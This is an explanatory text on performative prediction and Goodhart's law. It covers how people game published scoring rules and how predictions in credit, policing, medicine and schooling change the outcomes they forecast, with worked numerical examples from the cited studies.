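An expectation of 4% is too high because it leads to inflation of only 3%, while an expectation of 2% leads to inflation of 2% and is therefore correct. The 2% expectation is a fixed point of the kind the 1954 theorem describes, but here people form the forecast themselves and nobody has to publish it.

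Suppose the bank becomes more permissive and allows inflation of 2.5% plus half of expected inflation. The fixed point moves to 5%. If people always expect last year's inflation rate, inflation will be 3.5% in the first year, 4.25% in the second and about 4.6% in the third. With the output equation above, production will be 3 points above normal in the first year, then 1.5, then 0.75. If people understand the new rule and believe the bank will follow it, they will expect 5% immediately and production will not rise.

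The size of the error in a policy simulation depends on how fast people learn. Lucas expected them to adapt slowly in most cases, and he accepted that some parameters drift for other reasons, such as new technology. After his critique, many macroeconomists turned to models that include expectations explicitly and separate them from people's tastes and the available technology. They hoped that tastes and technology would stay the same when policy changed.

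In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart wrote that his remark contained the core of the Lucas critique but was somewhat more general. Authorities that announce a target have a reason to claim success, so they too may change their behaviour, or they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

### A formula that applicants can game

Nearly fifty years after his original remark, Goodhart helped put it into mathematical form. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest past data and then publishes it. Later applicants want high scores and can game the formula by altering their features at some cost.

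Suppose one extra unit of a feature raises an applicant's score by *b*, and adding *a* units costs the applicant ½*ca*². The applicant's net gain, *ba* − ½*ca*², is largest when *a* = *b*/*c*. This adds *b* × *b*/*c* = *b*²/*c* to the score, an error that Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, every applicant adds 2 units at a cost of 4, and every score is 8 points too high.

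The statistician can correct the scores by subtracting 8 from each, which makes the predictions as accurate as they would have been with honest data. But all the applicants keep altering the feature, even though none of them benefits, because anyone who stopped would save 4 and lose 8 points.

If the cost of exaggerating depends on the percentage change in a feature, which may be more realistic for company accounts, a large firm will exaggerate by more than a small one. The statistician then has to lower b instead of subtracting a constant. If b was 5 in the honest data and c is 16, the right value is 4. Firms then overstate the feature by 4/16, or 25%, and 4 × 1.25 = 5, so the score is correct again.

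For other kinds of cost, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general method. For each possible formula, the statistician adjusts the past data as people would have changed them in response, then picks the formula that best fits its adjusted data. This follows Lucas's advice, because it treats behaviour as a result of the formula instead of assuming it stays the same.

Ridge regression, a common technique for avoiding errors due to noise, also reduces gaming. It limits the sum of the squared coefficients in a formula, and Goodhart bias is proportional to that sum when every feature has the same quadratic cost. Halving all the coefficients would therefore cut the bias to a quarter. A statistician who cares only about accuracy will still choose larger coefficients than one who also counts what applicants spend on manipulation. Averaging two formulas that are equally easy to game can also lower this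 spending, by up to half if they rely on entirely different features.

These corrections work only if the statistician knows the cost of manipulation, and the simple ones work only if that cost is also the same for everyone. If c were 1 for some applicants and 2 for others, their scores would be 16 and 8 points too high, and subtracting the same number from every score could not correct both groups. Hennessy and Goodhart mention work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik in which differences like these make it impossible to remove the bias. Hennessy and Goodhart's own paper is purely mathematical, so it does not show how large the bias is in practice.

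### Law school rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year, using a formula that includes students' test scores, graduates' employment and surveys of each school's reputation. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, other administrators and faculty about the ranking's effects and reported the results in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007).

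They found that schools had reorganized their work around the formula. Schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores and on publicity aimed at the people who answered the reputation surveys. Admissions staff gave more weight to test scores, and careers staff put more effort into collecting employment figures.

Some schools also gamed the rules. The ranking then counted only full-time students' scores, so a school could improve its figures by admitting lower-scoring applicants to a part-time programme. If five students have scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170, the median is 160. Moving the two lowest scorers to the part-time programme raises it to 165, although the school still teaches the same five people.

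Rankings can also be self-fulfilling. Many people who answer the reputation surveys know little about most of the schools and may rely on earlier rankings. Applicants also use the rankings to choose a school. A small or accidental difference between two schools can therefore become a real difference in reputation and in their students' test scores.

Interviews are good evidence of how administrators understood their decisions, but they can't show what the schools would have done without a ranking. Competition for students might have led to larger merit scholarships anyway. The part-time tactic is harder to explain without the ranking, because it exploited a specific rule in the formula. Since one school can rise only if another falls, the schools as a group could spend a great deal on their rankings without improving their average position, much like Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants.

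### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for calculating what an option should cost. Traders' use of the formula may have made it more accurate, and later less so. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, by a certain date. Traders can look up all of the formula's inputs except the share's volatility, which measures how much the share's price will vary.

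Researchers can test the formula by calculating the volatility at which it gives an option's market price. If the formula is right, options on the same share with the same expiry date should give the same volatility, whatever their strike prices.

Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo (2003) used interviews with people involved in the market and historical records to study the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. At first, option prices often differed considerably from those given by the Black-Scholes formula. Traders then began to carry printed sheets of prices calculated from the formula, which they used to find underpriced options to buy and overpriced ones to sell. These trades pushed market prices toward the calculated ones, and by the 1980s the formula fitted well. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) calls this the standard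 demonstration that using a model can make it true.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the improvement is that trading became cheaper in those years. The formula assumes that trading costs nothing, so prices might have moved toward the formula's values even if few traders had used it.

The close fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than 20% in one day. Since then, options that pay out after a large fall have usually cost more than the formula implies. For example, if a share costs 100 dollars and has a volatility of 20%, the formula gives a price of about 4 cents, ignoring interest, for the right to sell it at 80 dollars within three months. If traders fear another crash and pay 40 cents, the implied volatility is about 30%, even if options with a strike price of 100 dollars still imply 20%. Traders continued to use the formula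 after 1987, for example to compare options with different strike prices, so use alone did not keep it accurate.

MacKenzie distinguished several grades of performativity, and De Unánue and Sobrino summarize the first three:

- Generic performativity means only that people use a model.
- Effective performativity means that its use changes their behaviour.
- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that its use makes the world more like the model.

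MacKenzie added the term "counterperformativity" for cases in which using a model makes the world less like it. Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity correspond to self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. Option prices moved toward the formula before 1987, which may be a Barnesian effect. The 1987 crash may be an example of counterperformativity. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from option theory that required them to sell shares as prices fell. Their sales may have worsened the crash, which was inconsistent with the formula's assumption that prices move without jumps. How much portfolio insurance contributed remains uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened in October 1987 without it.

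### Measurement without stakes

Law schools and option traders had money at stake, but psychologists have also studied whether measurement can affect people when little or nothing depends on the result. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a random half of the participants whether they intend to do something, such as give blood or vote, and later compare how many people in each half did it. If asking the question changes behaviour, psychologists call this a question-behaviour effect.

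Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests in a 2016 meta-analysis and found a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of the people who were not asked the question did something anyway, an effect of this size would mean that about 60% of those who were asked did it.

The true effect may be smaller, because the analysis covered only published tests, and studies that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't. An earlier review of health behaviour experiments by Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found a much weaker effect and signs of this publication bias. Most of these experiments also ask people about their own future actions, which may prompt them to make a plan. A statistic that an office collects without a person's knowledge gives no such prompt, and could affect that person only if someone acted on it.

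## Credit scores and the borrowers and lenders who respond to them (2010 to 2025)

Since the mid-1990s, American lenders and investors have relied on the FICO score more than on any other measure of a borrower's credit. Credit bureaus calculate it from a person's borrowing history, using software from the Fair Isaac Corporation. It ranks people by their chance of having trouble with a debt, from a single missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800. The score leaves out income and assets, so a careful lender has to ask about those separately. In response to such a score, borrowers can try to raise it and lenders can stop checking anything else.

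### Loans just above and below 620

In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, cautioned against lending to people with credit scores below 620. Investors in riskier "subprime" mortgages followed the same cutoff after 2000. They bought the loans through securitization, in which a financial firm pools many loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less to lose if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to investigate the borrower.

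Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this idea in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), using more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. They compared borrowers on either side of a credit score of 620. Someone with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as someone with 619, so a sudden change in defaults at that point probably comes from something other than credit history. They concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers provide little proof of income, so a lender has to make an effort to learn whether that income is stable. Economists call what the lender learns "soft information" because, unlike a score, it is hard to pass on to an investor.

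Investors held more than twice as many low-documentation loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below it. The loans above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but more of them defaulted within two years. The difference was about 0.5 to 1.25 percentage points, compared with an average default rate of 5%. Keys and his co-authors concluded that lenders had screened borrowers less carefully when the loans were easier to sell.

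Two other comparisons support this. For loans with full documentation, the cutoff was 600, and again about twice as many loans lay just above it as just below it, but default rates on the two sides did not differ significantly. This makes sense if soft information matters less when the borrower has supplied full records. In 2002 and 2003, Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending that made some loans harder to securitize. The differences at 620 shrank while the states enforced these laws strictly and returned soon after the states repealed them. Borrowers who had learned about the cutoff could not easily have caused such quick changes, because raising a FICO score usually takes three to six months.

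The study's data, however, included only loans that lenders had already sold, so the researchers had to infer from the number of loans that those above 620 were easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) argue that this account fits neither the history of the cutoff nor the data. They propose that lenders checked applicants below 620 more carefully to follow the guidelines, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. Among loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, defaults jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not.

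Keys and his co-authors replied that this comparison wrongly combined loans sold to private investors with loans sold to the two companies, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) added prime loans and loans that banks had kept, and again found that securitization affected low-documentation subprime lending. The state laws are hard to reconcile with the rival explanation, since they should not have changed the value of checking an applicant. Under both explanations, lenders treated people with nearly identical scores differently, so the cutoff changed the lending that the score was supposed to inform. The explanations differ on whether securitization was the reason.

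### A default model that missed the change

A model that predicts defaults from scores alone can fail if lenders stop collecting soft information. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied securitized subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As securitization increased, interest rates on new loans depended increasingly on hard information. A default model fitted to the years with little securitization predicted too few defaults in the later years, especially among borrowers with low scores or little documentation.

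This can happen without any change in the borrowers. Suppose that 100 people with a score of 640 apply for loans. Eighty have steady jobs and a 5% chance of default, and 20 have unsteady jobs and a 30% chance. A lender that checks jobs accepts only the 80 with steady ones, and a model trained on its records predicts a 5% default rate for that score. If the lender stops checking and accepts everyone, the default rate rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The model still predicts 5%, because its past accuracy depended on job checks that its data did not record.

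Retraining would correct the prediction to 10%, but only after the extra loans had gone bad. The lender also wouldn't learn from it that investigating jobs could halve the default rate again. Lucas described the same problem, but with consumers and firms instead of lenders.

### Applicants who respond to a published rule

In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the borrowers' side of the problem a mathematical form, called strategic classification. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes it as a game between a decision-maker and the people it judges. For a lender, the game has three steps:

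1. The lender publishes a rule for accepting applicants.
2. Each applicant compares the gain from being accepted with the cost of changing their features, and makes the cheapest change that gets them accepted if the gain is larger.
3. The lender sees only the changed features and applies the rule to them.

The lender moves first and knows how hard each change is for applicants, so it can choose the rule that will be most accurate after they respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Perdomo and colleagues later tested repeated retraining on simulated loan applicants who respond this way.

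Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 600. A loan is worth 200 dollars to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 5 dollars without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Applicants will therefore pay to raise their scores by up to 40 points. If the lender sets the threshold at 600, everyone with a true score of at least 560 will reach it, and the lender will accept many applicants with true scores below 600.

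The lender can respond by moving the threshold to 640. Only applicants with true scores of at least 600 can reach that, so the lender now accepts exactly the people it wanted. But qualified applicants with true scores between 600 and 640 have to pay up to 200 dollars each to reach the threshold, or about 100 dollars on average if their true scores are evenly spread. The cost a rule imposes on qualified people in this way is its *social burden*. The lender's error rate, which is zero here, does not include it.

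The defence is less accurate when some people can change their scores more cheaply than others, because no single threshold is right for both groups. Suppose a second group of applicants has to pay 10 dollars per point and so will buy only 20 points. With the threshold at 640, the lender rejects people in this group with true scores between 600 and 620, who would have been good borrowers. Lowering the threshold to 620 lets them in, but it also lets in people from the first group with true scores as low as 580.

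In the first example, 40 points cost 200 dollars wherever an applicant starts. Podimata calls such costs separable, meaning that the cost of a change is the cost of the new features minus the cost of the old ones. Hardt and his colleagues showed that one can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, even for some problems that are otherwise hard to learn. They also proved that learning can be impossible when costs are not separable.

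### Gaming and improvement

The example assumes that all changes are gaming, which would place it closest to the adversarial category of Goodhart failure. But applicants may also change in ways that make them better borrowers. A lender that suppresses every response will discourage these improvements too.

In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for keeping money in digital accounts. Rewarding savings produces better borrowers if the balance helps them make repayments after losing a job. But if careful people who would repay anyway just tend to have more savings, a careless applicant can raise their score by moving borrowed money into the account for a week, without becoming more likely to repay.

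Savings and repayment can go together in past loan records whether or not saving helps people repay. To reward only improvement, a lender has to know which features *cause* repayment. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2020 that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a problem of causal inference. A lender could try to do this with an experiment, for instance by paying a random half of its customers to save and comparing how many in each half repay their next loan.

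Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan have also studied rules that reward useful effort. A lender could use only the features that cause repayment, so that people who tried to raise their scores would also become better borrowers. But this can make predictions less accurate, because features that don't cause repayment, such as the number of open credit lines, may still help predict it.

### Giving less weight to features that people can change

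A lender can keep such a feature but give it less weight, which reduces both the reward for gaming and the usefulness of the feature. Suppose that a feature *x* measures creditworthiness perfectly in honest data, so the correct weight is 1. When the lender uses a weight of *b*, each applicant raises the feature by *b* × *g*, where *g* is that person's ability to game. Let *x* and *g* be unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The lender can subtract the average amount of gaming, but not the differences between people, and the average squared error is:

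(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in creditworthiness, and the second is the error from differences in gaming. With a weight of 1, the error is 1, no better than giving everyone the average prediction. A lender that repeatedly refits the rule to the latest data eventually settles on a weight of about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is lower, at about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

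The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data contain less gaming, and refitting would give a weight of 0.74. The lender therefore has to commit to underusing the data. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik suggest that a search engine or a government programme may be able to do this, whereas competition pushes lenders who use credit scores toward whatever weight best fits the current data. They mention that government policy or collusion between lenders could make decisions in such a market more accurate.

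Gaming can even improve predictions if the best borrowers find it easiest, because the lender can then identify them by their altered features. A lender can't assume this without evidence on who games the rule and how much effort or money it takes them.

### An experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured these costs and then tested a rule that allowed for them. They modelled their experiment on lending apps common in Kenya, which decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the researchers paid people for using their phones the way a particular type of person would.

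The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, and the researchers used these weeks to learn which features predicted characteristics such as income. In other weeks they offered randomly chosen rewards for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how much participants changed it.

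Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to rewards as the number of people called during working hours. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

The final stage offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard prediction rule or a "strategy-robust" one, and also randomized whether people saw the formula. Those who did also got a calculator showing what they could earn. Both rules were linear formulas with at most three features, but the robust rule accounted for how people would respond.

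The standard formula for income deducted about 0.4 US cents for each text sent. In the researchers' model, people change a behaviour by the reward divided by its cost, as Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants do. With an estimated cost of 0.035, the deduction would lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts in a week (0.395/0.035). The robust formula cut the deduction to about 0.1 cents, which would reduce the change to about three texts. It gave outgoing calls almost the same weight as the standard formula did, because calls were harder to manipulate.

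The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of each rule across all the characteristics tested. The error is the difference between what a participant was paid under the rule and what they would have been paid if the rule had been applied to their true characteristics.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
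| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse on the training data, as the theory predicts, but its error was about 11% lower than the standard rule's once people could see the formula. Compared with the error of the standard rule when kept secret, error was 23% higher with the standard formula disclosed and 9.3% higher with the robust formula disclosed. These increases were 23% and about 8% in an April 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, and 17% and 6% in a July 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*. In all three versions, the robust rule had the lower error after disclosure.

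The experiment is stronger evidence than a simulation because people really did try to game the rules, but nobody borrowed or repaid anything. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the differences in income to begin with. The rewards targeted fixed characteristics, so the results can't show whether a robust rule would discourage real improvement. The model overestimated the damage from gaming, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule when the actual error was $4.64. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

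A lender would also need to estimate the costs of gaming, and experiments like this are expensive. The study's online appendix (2026) examines a cheaper method, asking people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. The answers implied a cost of 3.8 for sending texts, more than 100 times the experimental estimate. Even so, the model predicts that a rule based on the survey would capture about 80% of the robust rule's advantage for income, but none of its advantage for intelligence.

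### Secrecy as a defence

Many companies protect their rules by keeping them secret and retraining them when they stop working. The Kenyan results suggest that secrecy helps at first. Participants who knew only which characteristic the app was meant to detect often guessed wrong about how to imitate it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could see the formula. With the formula secret, the robust rule performed only about as well as the other rule.

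But each participant faced a given secret rule only briefly, and people with more time can work one out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals, then took 30,000 dollars in one day and disappeared. A lender may see no sign of gaming until it has lost the money.

Rules can also leak to people who have more influence over the data than ordinary applicants do. According to the 2020 draft of the Kenyan study, local officials in Colombia learned how a formula determined eligibility for social programmes, then manipulated it by an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. This supports keeping a formula secret, but it also shows how costly a leak can be when a rule depends on secrecy.

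Retraining a scoring rule may not repair the damage done when people adapt to it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three behaviours, one of which was very informative but easy to change. The average squared error was about 4,200 after people responded to the standard rule, 1,490 after they responded to a retrained one, and 4,210 after the next. Each new rule looked accurate on the data used to train it but failed once people adapted. A rule designed to withstand such responses had an error of about 7. The researchers chose numbers that made gaming unusually harmful, and they note that in other cases repeated retraining settles on a stable rule.

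Secrecy also hurts honest applicants, who can't tell what to improve if they don't know why a lender rejected them. European data protection law requires organizations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, which limits how much lenders can keep secret.

A lender might instead disclose one model and use another. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, show mathematically that this can give the lender a lower error than any single model could. Suppose that two groups of applicants would repay 70% and 30% of the time, and that a group's repayment rate rises by 0.1 points for each point its disclosed forecast is above 50% and falls by 0.1 points for each point below. If the lender has to use the forecasts it discloses, it does best with forecasts of 75% and 25%, which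 give an average squared error of 0.20. If it tells the groups that their chances of repaying are 100% and 0% but privately uses 75% and 25%, the private forecasts match the groups' actual repayment rates and the error falls to 0.1875.

The lender's predictions improve because the false forecast makes more people in the weaker group default. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also consider lenders that limit the deception to protect their reputation or keep customers, and conclude that these limits are not enough to protect borrowers. They recommend regulation that holds institutions accountable for the difference between the model they disclose and the one they use. A regulator with access to both models could detect that difference, which an applicant cannot see from a single decision.

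## Predictions that direct police, doctors and schools (2016 to 2025)

Loan applicants may change their behaviour to get a better score, but a prediction can also change outcomes or records when the people it describes never hear of it. For example, a police department may respond to a prediction by sending more patrols to a district, or a doctor may respond by withholding a treatment.

### Drug crime in Oakland

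Police record only the crimes that they find or that someone reports. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how this affects crime forecasts, using drug crimes in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, people used drugs at similar rates across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

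Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm on the records for each day of 2011. It came from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, and it assumes that each crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

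That result comes from uneven records and does not involve a feedback loop. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for the following days. The forecasts for targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

The study assumed the 20% figure and did not observe police following the forecasts. In a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum mentions that the study also assumed people commit drug crimes where they live. Street dealing could be more concentrated than drug use, so part of the difference between the two maps may reflect real differences in where drug crimes occur.

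### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed mathematically that a feedback loop can mislead police even if they record every crime they find. Their model is an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send a patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

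Suppose that a patrol finds a crime with probability 0.11 in district A and 0.10 in district B. If a share *x* of patrols goes to A, then A's share of new records is:

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

If patrols were proportional to crime, A would get 0.11/0.21 of them, or about 52%. But if A has 60% of the patrols, it produces 62% of the new records, and if it has 80%, it produces 81%. A's share of new records is always a little larger than its share of patrols, so its share of the urn tends to 100%, even if B starts with most of the records.

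A's share of the records can grow very slowly. An urn that starts with 100 records, 60 of them from A, would typically contain about 11,000 before A's share reached 70%, because the old records outweigh the new ones. A system that uses only recent data changes faster. If each month's patrols followed the previous month's records, A's share would rise from 60% to 80% within a year and to 99% within four years.

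If the two districts had equal crime rates, the share would settle at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck. If each district started with one record, every split would be equally likely. The police would never learn from their records that the crime rates were equal.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled districts. The police keep each record from A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and each record from B with a probability equal to A's share. With 80% of patrols in A, 1,000 patrols produce about 88 records in A and 20 in B. Keeping 20% of A's records and 80% of B's leaves 17.6 and 16, which brings A's share of new records back to 52%. Any other split of patrols gives the same share, as long as both districts get some. Dividing each district's records by its number of patrols would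 also work, without discarding data.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where patrols go. If reports match the true crime rates and have the same weight as crimes that patrols find, A's long-run share in the model is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. If reports have only a tenth of the total weight, the share is 62%.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm with the Oakland data. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, where the correct split was 56.7% to 43.3%. Without the correction, the split varied widely across 300 simulated one-year runs. With it, the forecasts stayed around the correct split, though still noisy.

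The correction assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If officers stop twice as many people in A, each patrol there will find more crime, and discounting the records will not remove this difference. The correction also cannot help once every patrol goes to A, because B then produces no new records.

### Accurate models that harm patients

When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors sometimes reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because their forecasts are worse.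 But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it helped.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. With radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, 70 of the first group still survive, but only 30 of the second. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months.

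The AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with the worse forecasts now do even worse.

Checking the model's calibration would reveal a change, because the forecast for fast-growing tumours is 50% and only 30% of those patients now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than measures like the AUC. If the hospital responded by retraining the model, the new forecast would be 30%, which is correct, and the hospital would continue to withhold treatment. This is an example of the stable points described by the theory of repeated retraining. The average squared error would fall from 0.23 before the policy to 0.21. Since the new records include no treated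 patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital could not learn from them that treatment would help.

The opposite mistake is to abandon a useful model. Suppose that one group of patients has a 20% risk of a heart attack and another has 10%, and doctors start giving the first group a drug that halves its risk. Both groups now have a 10% risk, so the model's AUC falls to 0.5, no better than chance. If a hospital dropped the model for this reason and stopped giving the first group the drug, that group's risk would return to 20%.

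A change in AUC can therefore be a good or bad sign. The table lists the cases van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out for a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

| New policy | Previous policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
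| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

They also proved that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has had no effect on outcomes. Either the hospital treated the same patients as before, or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

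These results come from mathematics and simulations, not patient records, so they can't show how often such harm occurs. The simulations suggest that the harm doesn't require extreme treatment effects, and in some, a harmful policy raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Doctors also use real scores in this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with poor forecasts from aggressive treatment. According to *From algorithms to action*, the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models does not protect against models that are accurate in testing but harmful in use.

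In intensive care, a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life support. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. After life support ends, a patient who would have recovered and one who would have died anyway both die, so both deaths appear to confirm the forecast.

A fixed rule can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Improvements in the machine might make some of these patients good candidates, but the hospital's data would never show this.

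*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, much like the correction for police records. This approach has the same limitation as in the urn model, since it fails if no patient with a bad forecast gets treatment. Some doctors may treat such patients anyway, which would provide useful data, but they may choose those who look stronger than their scores suggest.

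### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In a federal survey, about half of American public schools said that by the 2014-15 school year they had an early warning system to pick out likely dropouts for extra help. Wisconsin's system, which ran from 2012 to 2023, used more than 40 features to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk.

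Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students. It ranked the students well by risk. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and less than 70% of high-risk students.

The scores were far too pessimistic, especially for white students. White students with scores of around 35% graduated at a rate of 80%, as did non-white students with scores of around 60%. A school that helped students with the lowest scores first would therefore have favoured white students over non-white students with the same risk. Helping students graduate could make their scores look too pessimistic, but these gaps of 20 to 45 points are much larger than any effect the study found.

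The researchers estimated the effect of the high-risk label by comparing students on either side of a cutoff, as Keys and his co-authors did with borrowers around a credit score of 620. Students whose predicted chance of graduating was just below about 75.5% were labeled high risk, and those just above it were labeled moderate risk. Among the 1,888 students within one percentage point of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the label may have helped considerably or not at all. The estimated effect of being labeled moderate risk instead of low risk was 2.2 points, which was also uncertain.

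These estimates apply only to students near the cutoffs. They show that ranking students well is not enough to produce a clear improvement in graduation, though they don't show that the system failed. A label can help only if a school does something useful in response. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see the predictions.

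Schools may also have gained little from knowing which individuals were at risk. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available data and another only on features of schools and districts, such as size and local income. Of the 11% of students with the lowest predictions from the first model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the second model. If some form of help raised any such student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, giving it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would also be more useful for deciding what to do.

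However, this approach would miss struggling students in successful schools, and it depends on Wisconsin's unusually large differences between districts. Perdomo and colleagues caution against using it in places like New York City without further research.

The system's AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 an earlier study had estimated. The lower figure could mean that the model had become worse at identifying students at risk or that schools had helped some of those students graduate, and the AUC alone is not enough to tell which.

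### When to withhold or randomize predictions

A model's accuracy after deployment measures how well its predictions match outcomes under current decisions. That is enough for a hospital predicting how many beds it will need next month, as long as its treatment policy stays the same. To find out whether the model helps patients, the hospital also has to know what would have happened to them without it.

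Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly choose which caregivers see the predictions, then compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. Randomizing caregivers instead of patients makes it less likely that a doctor will apply what they learn from the predictions to patients in the comparison group. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is less reliable, because other things may change at the same time. A cutoff like Wisconsin's is useful when a trial is not possible, but it needs many people close to the cutoff and provides little evidence about anyone far from it.

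The US Department of Education tested early warning systems in a trial of 73 schools in 2014, assigning about half of the schools to adopt one. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also reports fewer course failures, whereas Perdomo and colleagues mention only the effect on absence. One year was too short to show whether more students would graduate.

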